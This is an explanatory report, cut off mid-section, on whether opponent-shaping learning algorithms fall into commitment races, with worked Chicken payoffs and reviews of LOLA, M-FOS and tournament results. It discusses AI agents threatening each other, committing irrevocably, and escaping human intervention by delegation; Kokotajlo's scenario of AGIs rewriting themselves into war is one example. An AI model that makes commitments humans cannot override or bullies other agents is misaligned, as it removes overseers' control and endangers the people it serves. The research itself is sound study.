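# Do learners that shape each other fall into commitment races?

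## Commitment races and learners that shape each other

In a commitment race, each agent gains by binding itself before the others do, so they all bind themselves earlier, and with less knowledge, than they would jointly choose. The usual example is two drivers heading straight at each other, each hoping to be first to throw the steering wheel out of the window. The term comes from work on how advanced AI systems might bargain with and threaten one another.

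Opponent shaping comes from machine learning. When two programs learn side by side, the behaviour of each decides part of what the other learns. A shaper is a learner that takes this into account: it chooses its behaviour partly for its effect on what the other agent learns next. ("Opponent" is just the customary word. It covers partners as well as rivals.)

In both cases, one agent gets its way because another adapts to it. A worry in the literature on commitment races is that if leading is an advantage, both agents will try to lead, and each may end up worse off than if it had followed. The same could plausibly happen when two shapers meet. Checking this requires a game with definite payoffs, an explicit version of the racing argument, and the learners' update rules.

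### Leading and following in Chicken

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested learning methods on Chicken, a game in which two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. In the payoffs below, the first number in each cell goes to the driver who picks the row.

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Go straight** | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

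A best reply is the move that earns most against a given move by the other side. The best reply to a driver who swerves is to go straight, which earns +1 instead of 0. The best reply to a driver who goes straight is to swerve, which earns −1 instead of −100. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other. Chicken has two obvious equilibria, in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. In a third, both drivers choose at random and go straight one time in a hundred. Swerving and going straight then both earn −0.01 on average, so neither driver has a reason to change, and they crash once in ten thousand rounds on average.

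The payoffs are the same for both drivers, so they don't determine which one gets the +1, but the order of moves can. Suppose one driver (the Stackelberg leader) commits to a strategy first, and the other (the Stackelberg follower) sees it and plays a best reply. The leader then goes straight, the follower swerves, and the leader is certain to get the +1.

This advantage is fairly general. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) cites a theorem that in two-player games, a leader who can commit to a random mixture of actions does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the simultaneous-move game. In the paper's example, one of the leader's two actions is better whatever the follower does. With simultaneous moves, the leader plays that action and earns 2. If the leader instead commits to choosing between the two by a fair coin toss, the follower becomes indifferent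 between its own actions, and if it breaks the tie in the leader's favour, the leader averages 3.5. The follower's average payoff drops from 1 to 0.5.

A commitment only helps if the follower sees it, because otherwise the follower has nothing to respond to. In a game of chicken, a driver who rips out the steering wheel without the other driver seeing loses the ability to swerve and gains nothing.

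### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that consequentialist agents will compete to bind themselves early, sometimes with disastrous results. He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their options and give no weight to how those options came about.

Suppose such an agent learns that the other driver has already committed to going straight. It now loses 1 if it swerves and 100 if it doesn't, so it swerves. It ignores the fact that the other driver set up this choice on purpose, because that is in the past. It gives in to any credible threat unless it cares enough about its reputation in future encounters. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. Kokotajlo calls such agents "cowards" for the first behavior and "bullies" for the second.

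When two of these agents interact, the one that commits first largely controls the one that commits later, so each wants to commit first. But committing early means committing with less understanding of the world, the other agent and bargaining itself. Kokotajlo grants that each agent will weigh the value of further thought against the value of committing first, but he claims that the advantage of being first will lead each to commit much sooner than would otherwise be optimal. The agents collectively benefit from learning more before they commit, even though each benefits individually from committing sooner.

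Which agent is "first" here depends on what each has learned when it commits, not on the clock. Each agent learns about the other as it thinks, and at any point it yields to the commitments it has learned of so far. An agent built in March can lead one built in January if the older agent learns of the newer one's commitment before making its own. If one agent can read another's code and work out what it will commit to, the reader is a follower even when it acts earlier. Knowing more about an opponent can therefore be a handicap, because it gives an agent commitments to yield to.

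The disaster comes when both agents commit without knowing of the other's commitment, as when both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a more realistic case. Two artificial general intelligences (AI systems able to do more or less any intellectual work) each think for a while about game theory, and each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. Both commitments are defensive and would look sensible to the system making them, but the systems define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. The two rules agree when the parties' positions are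 symmetrical but can give different deals when they are lopsided. Many years later the systems meet, find that what one regards as its fair share counts as bullying under the other's definition, and lock themselves into all-out war.

This argument is informal and has no model behind it. Kokotajlo labelled it "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and wrote that he was not certain the problem was a big one, though in 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to be thinking about. The pressure to commit early is real in Chicken, but its strength depends on quantities the argument leaves open. Suppose an agent must decide, with no news of the other, whether to bind itself to going straight, and let *q* be the chance that the other has already done so in equal ignorance. Binding then earns −100 with probability *q* and +1 otherwise, or 1 − 101*q* on average. If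 waiting means ending up as the follower, waiting earns −1, so binding is better only while *q* is below 2/101, about 2 percent. If a crash earned −2 instead, the limit would rise to two thirds. With the table's crash payoff of −100, an agent that expects others to reason as it does has a strong motive to find out what the other has done before it binds itself.

The worry has since entered mainstream AI risk research. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people might let AI agents make commitments in order to build trust, and that these commitments may be credible only to the extent that humans can't intervene. This gives people a reason to delegate more to the agents. If several parties do so and their agents make incompatible commitments, the result could be a commitment race or open conflict.

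### From naive learners to shapers

Kokotajlo's agents reason their way to a commitment. Most AI systems get their behaviour from training, in small steps. A learning agent has a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and a set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, that fix the policy. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of two agents and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) for the payoff agent 1 can expect, given both. The simplest way to learn is to repeat this update:

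θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient ∇₁V₁ is the direction in which a small change in agent 1's parameters raises its payoff fastest, and the learning rate δ sets how far the policy moves in one update. An agent that learns this way, treating the other agent's parameters as fixed, is called a naive learner.

In Chicken, if agent 1 goes straight with probability *x* and agent 2 with probability *y*, agent 1's expected payoff is *x* − *y* − 100*xy*, which has slope 1 − 100*y* in *x*. So if agent 1 is a naive learner, it raises *x* when agent 2 goes straight less than one time in a hundred, and lowers it when agent 2 goes straight more often than that. It moves gradually towards its best reply, which makes it a natural follower.

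Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the alternative. Their method, usually shortened to LOLA, is the historical origin of opponent shaping. The agent assumes that its opponent is a naive learner and predicts the opponent's next step:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

It then climbs its own payoff as that payoff will stand after the step:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

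*COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls η the look-ahead rate. It is the learning rate that the shaper assumes its opponent has, which may differ from the opponent's actual rate. The predicted step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, because agent 2 will learn something different if agent 1 behaves differently. The gradient now includes that effect, which is called differentiating through the opponent's update.

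Garrido-Merchán illustrates the effect of shaping with two agents that each control a single number, *x* for agent 1 and *y* for agent 2. Agent 1's payoff is *xy* and agent 2's is −*xy*. A naive agent 1 follows the slope *y*. A naive agent 2 is about to change *y* by −η*x*, where η is the step size, so an agent 1 that merely foresaw this move would follow *y* − η*x*. A shaper instead maximises *x*(*y* − η*x*), whose slope is *y* − 2η*x*. The second η*x* appears because raising *x* makes agent 2 lower *y* even more. When *x* and *y* both start at 0.5 and η is 0.1, two naive learners spiral away from the balance point at zero, and their distance from it grows from 0.707 to 0.907 in fifty steps. If a shaper replaces agent 1, the distance shrinks to 0.502.

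The original LOLA was slightly cruder than this. Foerster and colleagues used a linear approximation and kept only the term for influencing the opponent's step, omitting the term for merely anticipating it. Some later methods keep both terms.

Shaping is relevant to commitment races because it is a limited form of leadership. A true leader would choose its policy by the payoff it gets once the follower has settled into a best reply. Garrido-Merchán writes down the gradient such a leader would follow. It has two terms, the direct effect of the leader's policy on its own payoff and the indirect effect through the follower's settled response. LOLA replaces that settled response with a single learning step, which makes a shaper a leader with a very short horizon.

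LOLA also leads on the assumption that the other agent will follow. Researchers classify learners by order of awareness. A naive learner is order 0, an agent that models a naive learner is order 1, an agent that models an order-1 learner is order 2, and so on. Standard LOLA is order 1, so when two LOLA learners meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. Willi and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent acts as though it could shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces one of LOLA's failures to the same source, with the agents trying to "enforce compliance by accelerating forwards" because they assume that the opponent will respond. LOLA learners have no means of making a promise, so this is about as close as they can get to an irrevocable commitment.

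Shaping became known for its results in a friendlier game, though, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets −1 (a year in prison, in the traditional story). If both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other −3. Defecting is better in any single round, whatever the other player does. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same players meet round after round with no known end, and cooperation can be worthwhile because each can respond to the other's past behaviour. The best-known strategy for doing this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move. Machine learning researchers had long struggled to get learning algorithms to reach anything but mutual defection, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*.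 Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy of five probabilities, the chance of cooperating in the opening round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They then trained pairs of agents from random starting points, fifty times. Naive pairs ended up near −2 per round and LOLA pairs near −1. The LOLA pairs' policies matched tit-for-tat about 81 percent of the time, against 21 percent for the naive pairs.

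A reader who knew only this result might conclude that learning-aware agents are the cure for conflict. The Chicken results point the other way.

### Four marks of a race

A commitment race, as Kokotajlo describes it, meets four conditions: an agent gains by leading, it can bind itself visibly, it has an incentive to bind early, and both agents lose if both bind. A learner never announces a commitment, so we have to look for each condition in what happens during training.

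It is easiest to check whether an agent gains by leading. The test is to replace one of two naive learners with a shaper and see whether the shaper gets a higher payoff than the learner it replaced. In the Chicken experiments of Lu and colleagues, two naive learners averaged about 0, while a LOLA learner facing a naive one averaged 0.94 and held its opponent to −0.97. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that switching from naive learning to LOLA against a naive opponent raised an agent's payoff from −1.99 to −1.28 and the opponent's from −1.99 to −1.54. The leader therefore gained in both games, but the follower lost only in Chicken. Beyond these simple learners, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that shapers built on language models outperformed their opponents in several repeated games.

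A learner can be bound by parameters that stay fixed or change slowly compared with the other agent's. Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights (a network's parameters, held fixed after training) as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment, and he treats a slowly updating learner paired with a fast one as leader and follower. Commitment is easier to observe here than in bargaining. A naive learner doesn't need to read its opponent's code or rely on a promise, because the opponent's failure to adjust is reflected directly in the slope of the learner's own payoff.

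The leader does need accurate information about the follower. The basic LOLA agent reads its opponent's parameters directly. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that infers them from play, in a grid game where two agents collect coins and taking a coin of the other's colour hurts the other. The share of coins that agents took in their own colour, a measure of cooperation, fell from about 80 percent to about 60 percent when they had to infer the parameters. Most deployed systems would have to do the same.

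If learners had an incentive to bind early, they would rush to take a hard position before the opponent's policy settled. Lu and colleagues saw something like this in Chicken, where LOLA moved to going straight with high probability after a single update against most random starting policies. They also trained M-FOS, a shaper that learns from experience how to steer an opponent across many updates. When M-FOS started from a random policy, it lost to LOLA, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When it could also choose its starting policy, it won, 0.5 to −1.5. The only change was that M-FOS could now influence LOLA before LOLA's first update, so a head start of one update decided the winner. M-FOS moved first in Kokotajlo's sense, which depends on who adapts to whom.

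The remaining question is how much damage results when both sides bind themselves, which for learners means comparing two shapers with two naive learners. In Chicken, two LOLA learners averaged −85.96, while two naive learners averaged about 0. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners averaged −1.04 each, which is better than two naive learners do and better than either side does when only one of them shapes. The same update rule produces something that looks very much like a race in Chicken and the opposite in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, so whether shapers are racers depends on the game.

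Another weakness of the comparison is that a learner can keep adjusting, while a driver who has thrown the steering wheel out of the window can't. If two naive learners both end up going straight in Chicken, the slope for each is 1 − 100, or −99, which is the strongest push towards swerving in the game. They back off as long as their parameters still respond. A double commitment then causes a bad stretch of training instead of a permanent disaster, and if the training takes place in simulation, it may harm nobody. The ability to adjust also reduces the gain from leading. A leader that would swerve as soon as its opponent stood firm hasn't really bound itself, and an opponent able to work that out has every reason to stand firm.

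But learners that are free to adjust may still not adjust in time. The two LOLA learners could change their parameters at each of a hundred updates, yet their average score was still close to −100, the score for crashing in every round. Lu and colleagues take this to suggest that LOLA keeps heading straight whether or not its opponent swerves. An analogy with commitment therefore needs to explain lock-in, a state in which an agent can no longer change its behaviour or changes it too slowly to matter. For the LOLA pair, that explanation should start with what the update rule does when each learner treats the other as the follower.

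## What happens when both learners expect to lead

LOLA's update rule is enough to explain why two LOLA learners crash in Chicken. The calculation below is original to this report. It applies the exact form of the update to the Chicken payoffs given earlier, with each learner directly adjusting its probability of going straight.

### Why a shaper speeds up

Let *p* and *q* be the chances that players 1 and 2 go straight. Their expected payoffs are

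V₁ = *p* − *q* − 100*pq*

V₂ = *q* − *p* − 100*pq*

A naive player 1 follows the slope of V₁ in *p*, which is 1 − 100*q*. A shaper first predicts player 2's next step. If player 2 is naive and the look-ahead rate is *a*, that step is

Δ*q* = *a*(1 − 100*p*)

The shaper puts *q* + Δ*q* in place of *q* in its own payoff and takes the slope of the result, allowing for the fact that Δ*q* itself depends on *p*. The slope comes to

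1 − 100*q* + 20000*ap*

The last term is never negative, so shaping can only increase a player's incentive to go straight. Suppose *p* and *q* are both 0.5 and *a* is 0.01. The naive slope is −49, so a naive learner becomes less likely to go straight, while the shaper's slope is +51, so a shaper becomes more likely to.

The gap of 100 between the two slopes has two sources. First, the shaper predicts that player 2 is about to cut its chance of going straight from 0.5 to 0.01. At 0.01, going straight and swerving have the same expected payoff for player 1, so this prediction alone raises the slope from −49 to 0. The other 51 comes from player 1's influence on player 2, because a naive player 2 will cut its chance of going straight further the more often player 1 goes straight.

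If player 2 is naive and has a learning rate of 0.01, player 1's prediction is correct and player 2 gives way. But if player 2 is also a shaper, its slope is +51 too, and it advances when player 1 expects it to retreat. Nothing in the rule corrects this mistake. Both players are free to adjust, but every adjustment pushes them toward going straight. Even when both are certain to go straight, a shaper's slope is +101, while a naive learner's is −99, because each shaper predicts that the other's probability of going straight will drop from 1 to 0.01 in a single step.

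How aggressive the rule is depends on the look-ahead rate. When a crash is certain, the slope is 20000*a* − 99, so a shaper with a look-ahead rate below about 0.005 still backs off. The outcome also depends on where the players start. If player 1 starts at 0.5 and player 2 at 0.3, both push forward at first, but player 1's slope is 71 and player 2's is only 11. With small steps of equal size, player 1 reaches certainty when player 2 is near 0.25, and player 2 then gives way. If player 2 starts at 0.45 instead, it has passed 0.7 by the time player 1 reaches certainty, and the two crash. So a crash needs two shapers that start roughly level.

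Most experiments store a policy as log-odds, which can take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. This matters for the original LOLA because Foerster and colleagues used a straight-line approximation to estimate the effect of the opponent's step. Suppose both players again start with a 0.5 probability of going straight, and the learning rate and look-ahead rate are both 1. A naive learner's log-odds fall by 12.25, so it goes straight about five times in a million. Exact LOLA's log-odds rise by only 0.25, which raises its probability of going straight from 50 to 56 percent. The original LOLA's log-odds rise by 67, so in practice it always goes straight. Under the straight-line approximation, the shaper's estimated gains keep growing as it pushes player 2 back, although player 2 can't do more than swerve every time.

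### A head start against LOLA

Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of 1 in Chicken and random starting policies, about two thirds of which go straight between 27 and 73 percent of the time. Their paper gives the exact formula for LOLA, but the jump to going straight that they observed after one update fits the linear approximation better.

They designed M-FOS to do without any formula for the opponent's learning. It treats the whole learning process as an outer game in which each move lasts one update. M-FOS looks at both players' current policies and picks its own next policy outright, instead of taking a small step along a slope. Its score is the payoff it collects over 100 updates. It plays this outer game many times against a given kind of learner, and ordinary trial-and-error methods improve its choices. (The researchers tried both reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm, and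 reported the better result.)

Training two M-FOS agents against each other from scratch is unstable, and the outcome depends heavily on where they start. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained each agent only against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with the other M-FOS agent. The table gives both players' average payoffs for each pairing in Chicken, including one in which M-FOS could also choose its first policy. M-MAML is a comparison method that learns a good starting policy and then updates naively.

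| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| LOLA | M-MAML | 0.40 | −0.42 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, choosing its first policy | LOLA | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| M-FOS | M-MAML | 0.86 | −1.08 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| M-MAML | Naive | 0.27 | −0.27 |
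| M-MAML | M-MAML | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Naive | Naive | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These scores also reveal how often each pair crashed. The two payoffs in Chicken add up to zero unless both drivers go straight, and a crash costs them 200 between them. Two LOLA learners lost 171.92 per round between them, so they crashed about 86 percent of the time. Two M-FOS agents lost 0.02, or one crash in ten thousand rounds, which is the rate in the game's mixed equilibrium. (The scores are rounded, so the agents may also have been swerving nearly always.)

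When M-FOS started from a random policy against LOLA, the pair lost 0.07 per round and hardly ever crashed, because M-FOS gave way. M-FOS could have learned from training against LOLA that LOLA wouldn't swerve, while LOLA had learned nothing about M-FOS. This is a very small example of what Kokotajlo describes, where knowledge is a handicap.

When M-FOS could choose its first policy, the pair's joint loss rose to 1.0 per round, equivalent to half a crash per run of 100 rounds. One possible explanation is that M-FOS goes straight from the first round, while LOLA, whose starting policy is random, goes straight in that round half the time on average and then swerves in the other 99. M-FOS would then average 0.495 and LOLA −1.495, almost exactly the reported 0.5 and −1.5. This explanation is a reconstruction, because Lu and colleagues don't give round-by-round results for this match. If it is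 right, M-FOS got to lead for 99 rounds by taking a 50% chance of a crash in the first.

The update rule also suggests why LOLA would swerve. If M-FOS's log-odds of going straight are already extreme, a small change in them barely alters its behaviour. LOLA then predicts almost no response to its own behaviour, so its shaping terms shrink to nearly nothing, leaving little but the naive push to swerve. An extreme policy would thus act as a commitment, like throwing the steering wheel out of the window, which LOLA can detect because it reads its opponent's parameters.

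This reversal is direct evidence that acting first matters, but it is weaker evidence for a race. Kokotajlo's agents know less if they commit early. M-FOS did not have this disadvantage, because it had played LOLA many times in training before it made its opening move. Lu and colleagues also let only one side choose its first policy. If both could open by going straight, the situation would be more like two drivers throwing out their steering wheels at once.

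### Games in which two leaders collide

*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation for crashes in Chicken that extends beyond LOLA. A Stackelberg leader calculates the follower's best reply to each strategy, then chooses the strategy that does best given those replies. The paper shows that many learning methods replace one or both of these calculations with approximations that take less computation. Exact LOLA replaces each with a single gradient step. The Good Shepherd does the same, except that the follower takes many steps. LookAhead, an older method, also predicts one step by the follower, but it ignores the learner's own influence on that step.

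Garrido-Merchán writes that every opponent-shaping method in the literature approximates the extra term in a leader's gradient. Levi and colleagues make a narrower claim about M-FOS, which has no built-in assumption that the other agent follows. They argue that M-FOS approximates a leader only to the extent that the opponents it trains against play close to a best reply.

If shapers are approximate leaders, we can predict how two of them will fare by looking at what happens when both players choose their leader strategies. In some games, those strategies form an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares separately, and each hunter's leader strategy is to go for the stag. Levi and colleagues call a game non-coincidental if the two leader strategies, played together, are not an equilibrium. Chicken is non-coincidental because both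 leaders go straight, when the best reply to a player who goes straight is to swerve.

They measure the damage by the "arrogance penalty", which is the payoff a leader gets when the other player gives a best reply, minus the payoff it gets when the other player also leads. In Chicken this is 1 − (−100), or 101. The other penalties below follow from the same definition and each game's payoffs. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2, and both get nothing if the responder refuses.

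| Game | Leading while the other follows | Both leading | Arrogance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Chicken with a crash payoff of −3 | 1 | −3 | 4 |
| Ultimatum game, responder | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Ultimatum game, proposer | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Chicken with a crash payoff of −100 | 1 | −100 | 101 |

The penalty also generalises the earlier calculation about binding blind. An agent that must either bind itself or end up as the follower should bind only if the probability that the other has already bound itself is less than the gain from leading divided by the arrogance penalty. This threshold is 2/101 in Chicken, rising to one half if the crash payoff is −3, and three eighths for the proposer in the ultimatum game. So a well-informed agent has the least reason to risk binding first in the games with the worst crashes. LOLA can't take this into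 account, because its update rule ignores the possibility that the other agent is leading too.

A game can be non-coincidental without being dangerous. Levi and colleagues discuss a "market" game with no equilibrium. Two leaders get 0 each, while a leader facing a best reply gets −0.654, so the arrogance penalty is negative. A race therefore needs a positive penalty as well as conflicting leader strategies.

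Their treatment of the iterated prisoner's dilemma is less convincing. They count it among the games where leader strategies coincide, but they tested a version in which a player can only choose a point on the line between always defecting and tit-for-tat. Elsewhere they identify extortion as the leader strategy in the full game. Extortion makes full cooperation the best reply, and an extortioner doesn't fully cooperate, so two extortioners are not in equilibrium. The full game is therefore non-coincidental by the paper's own definition, and the success of LOLA pairs in it needs another explanation.

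### Whether the crash depends on an approximation

Levi and colleagues tested their theory by running exact LOLA in Chicken, averaging over 100 trials. It got the leader's payoff against a naive learner but crashed against a copy of itself. They therefore present failure in self-play (two copies of the same method playing each other) as expected of any method that approximates a leader. They exclude M-FOS agents trained on each other and SOS, a modified LOLA that limits the shaping term, because they say both address arrogance.

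Levi and colleagues use exact LOLA to demonstrate the crash, but in the version of Chicken that Willi and colleagues tested earlier, exact LOLA swerved at high look-ahead rates. SOS, which Levi and colleagues exempt, crashed in that test, as did the straight-line form of LOLA. Chicken was the only game in which Willi and colleagues saw the two forms of LOLA learn different behaviour.

The settings may explain some of this. In the formulas of Willi and colleagues, one number is both the learning rate and the look-ahead rate, so a learner that looks far ahead also takes large steps. Levi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 and a look-ahead rate of 25. A learner with those settings predicts that the other learner will retreat completely from almost any position, while it moves forward slowly in small steps. That would produce a crash even without a straight-line approximation.

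Another set of experiments varied the look-ahead rate separately. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, let each learner predict how the other would act against it. A learner's policy sets how often it uses this prediction, how it responds if it predicts that the other will swerve or go straight, and what it does when it ignores the prediction. Each learner has to ignore the prediction at least one time in a thousand, because otherwise the two would predict each other's predictions forever. The learners update their policies after each round, for 1,000 updates.

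In the prisoner's dilemma, naive learners ended up defecting, even when they could predict each other. Two LOLA learners nearly always cooperated when their look-ahead rate was about three times their learning rate, even though the game had only one round and they had no chance to retaliate later. A learner with a look-ahead rate of 3 gained no advantage over one with a rate of 1, so neither had a reason to look further ahead than the other.

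Hutter's version of Chicken was milder than that of Lu and colleagues. Each player got 30 if both swerved and −30 if they crashed. If only one went straight, it got 40 and the other got 0. When two naive learners played, one ended up always going straight and the other always swerving, for an average of 20. With exact LOLA, a learner with a look-ahead rate of 3 beat everything else in the comparison. It averaged 33.0 against a rate of 1 (which got 9.8), 39.4 against a rate of 10 (which got 1.0) and 38.8 against a rate of 30 (which got 1.2). Looking further ahead thus helped only up to a point. A learner that looks too far ahead relies on a prediction that is no longer accurate, and in these matches it ended up as the follower.

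Two exact LOLA learners with the same look-ahead rate averaged between 19.7 and 22.5 across the four rates in this comparison, which is about what naive learners get and far from the −30 of a crash. The straight-line versions of both LOLA and SOS, however, crashed at high look-ahead rates. Hutter attributes the failure of SOS to its reliance on LookAhead. SOS keeps its update from pointing against LookAhead's, which was supposed to be safe to follow, but LookAhead's update is already calculated on the assumption that the opponent will back off. The calculation above shows the same problem, since foresight alone removed the whole incentive to swerve at a look-ahead rate of 0.01.

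Hutter's results, like those of Willi and colleagues, suggest that the worst crashes are due in large part to a poor approximation. But they don't show that exact shapers are safe, because Hutter's learners could predict each other's actions and lost much less in a crash relative to the gain from leading, and Levi and colleagues did get exact LOLA to crash in the harsher game. Nobody seems to have reconciled the three sets of results.

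Some of Hutter's learners also learned to commit to going straight. In a match between two SOS learners, the one with the higher look-ahead rate gradually stopped relying on its prediction of the other and went straight regardless, which Hutter compares to throwing out the steering wheel. The other learner could predict this, so it swerved. The first learner developed this commitment by following its gradient, without being programmed to commit, and it could still change its behavior later.

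Hutter also considers a meta-game between the people who deploy the learners. Each person chooses a learning method or its settings and receives the payoff that results from the learning. In Chicken, both would choose a look-ahead rate of 3 and end up with about 21 each, no better than with naive learners. The result is worse in the tandem game, where each player gains by raising its own number but both lose if the total gets too high. There, a LOLA learner exploits an SOS learner, but two LOLA learners do worse than two SOS learners, so the choice of method becomes a prisoner's dilemma. According to Hutter's formula, two naive or two SOS learners settle at a total of 1, with a joint payoff of 0. Two LOLA learners settle at about 1.31 with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, for a joint payoff of −0.82, and at 3 with a rate of 0.25, for a joint payoff of −12.

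### Shapers that trained only on followers

The most recent evidence comes from a tournament in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The methods played a version of Chicken with a mild crash. Both players get 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. Each pair of methods played many runs of 50 matches of 20 rounds each.

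M-FOS averaged 3.91 against a naive learner, which averaged 0.98. SHAPER, a related method that relies only on its memory of play, averaged 3.92 against the same kind of opponent. Both leaders therefore earned almost the maximum, and the naive learner got almost exactly the follower's payoff. But when M-FOS played SHAPER, they averaged 0.06 and 0.26 respectively. The tournament also included LOLA and a successor, POLA, in versions that estimate the opponent's policy from its actions. In all six pairings among these four shapers, neither side averaged more than 0.51. Each would have earned more by behaving as the naive learner did against M-FOS.

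These losses outweighed what the shapers gained from weaker opponents. The naive learner came second of seven in the Chicken tournament, ahead of all four of them, and M-FOS came last. (A tournament score depends on who takes part, of course, and a field full of naive learners would have favoured the shapers.)

The same four methods also played the stag hunt, where a player can get at most 4. Every pairing among them gave both sides between 3.51 and 3.97. Shapers coordinate when their leader strategies coincide and crash when those strategies conflict. This comparison is a clean test of the theory of Levi and colleagues, because only the game changed.

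M-FOS also did badly in Chicken against copies of itself, with the second-lowest self-play score in the tournament, after SHAPER. Yet in Lu and colleagues' experiments, two M-FOS agents crashed only once in ten thousand rounds. Differences in training probably explain this. Lu and colleagues gradually moved their agents from playing naive opponents to playing each other, while Lee and colleagues entered agents that had trained only against naive learners. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why their agents had mainly learned to exploit. M-FOS doesn't have LOLA's mistaken assumption written into its update rule, but an M-FOS agent can learn the same assumption by training only against naive learners.

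Standing firm lowered the payoff of Lee and colleagues' own method, DUOS, which learns a rule for updating a policy from the agent's own experience. In Chicken against M-FOS, a rule trained only on the iterated prisoner's dilemma did not give way and averaged 0.11. A rule trained on Chicken gave way and averaged 0.98, but this also raised M-FOS's average in that match from 0.30 to 3.87. In a field without SHAPER, the rule that gave way raised DUOS's overall score from 1.81 to 2.11 but dropped it from first place to third, because its opponents gained even more. A developer who cares about payoffs would choose the rule that gives way, but one who cares about beating competitors might not.

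Two copies of DUOS averaged 2.92 in Chicken, close to the 3 available when both swerve. This is weak evidence about selfish learners, because whenever DUOS played a copy of itself in training, Lee and colleagues credited each copy with the average of the two payoffs. Neither copy could therefore gain at the other's expense.

### How close this comes to a race

Chicken between shapers clearly has the first mark of a race, since leading was an advantage in every experiment that set a shaper against a naive learner. The fourth mark, damage when both try to lead, appeared in most experiments that paired two shapers. The main exceptions are the exact shapers studied by Willi and colleagues and by Hutter, and the M-FOS agents that trained on each other.

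The second mark, visible binding, depends on what the learners can observe. LOLA reads its opponent's parameters, and Hutter's learners can predict each other, so in both cases a learner can detect an opponent committed to going straight. In the 2026 tournament, M-FOS received its opponent's latest policy after each match, but SHAPER saw only the history of play, and the versions of LOLA and POLA had to estimate a policy from that history. An agent with only the history may need to crash several times before it can tell a firm opponent from one that is about to swerve.

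The evidence is thinnest for the third mark, an incentive to bind early. M-FOS gained a great deal from controlling its first policy, but it already knew its opponent. The shapers that trained only on naive learners did fix their habits before they knew whom they would meet, and they did worse as a result. But they had no incentive to fix them early. The researchers chose their training partners, and the results with DUOS suggest that broader training would have brought them higher rewards. In a commitment race, an agent binds itself early because it would lose the lead by waiting. LOLA learners crash simply because each is wrong about the other. A learner that knew it was facing another shaper might swerve, or might push harder to make the other swerve first.

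## Whether deeper awareness escalates or settles the contest

LOLA learners crash because each models the other as naive, so the natural fix is a better model. A learner could assume that it faces a LOLA learner, or a learner that itself assumes a LOLA opponent, and so on. Or it could look for a way of learning under which both learners' predictions are correct. Willi and colleagues worked out the theory of both fixes. Each fix settles some contests and escalates others.

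### The recursion and its limit

Foerster and colleagues already defined higher-order LOLA in their original paper. Willi and colleagues write it in terms of losses, which each player tries to make small. Let h₁ⁿ be the step that player 1 takes if it learns at order *n*, and let α be the look-ahead rate, which in their formulas is also the learning rate. Then

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)

and likewise for player 2. The recursion starts from a predicted step of zero, which gives the naive learner, and the next round gives exact LOLA.

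However high a learner climbs, it makes a mistake against a copy of itself, because it always places the copy one order too low. The mistake could still fade if the steps at successive orders grew more and more alike. Willi and colleagues call a pair of update rules f₁ and f₂ consistent if, at every point,

f₁ = −α ∇₁L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)

f₂ = −α ∇₂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)

If the recursion and its slopes both converge as the order rises, the limit is provably consistent, meaning that each player's rule is the right gradient step given the rule the other actually follows.

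The recursion doesn't always converge, and each further order requires a higher derivative. The paper's own method, COLA, therefore avoids the recursion. It trains two neural networks, one to compute each player's step, to satisfy the two equations as closely as possible across a chosen range of policies.

### The tandem game, worked through

The tandem game comes from *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*. Two cyclists sit on a tandem facing opposite ways, and each would rather pedal forwards. If *x* and *y* are their efforts, the losses are

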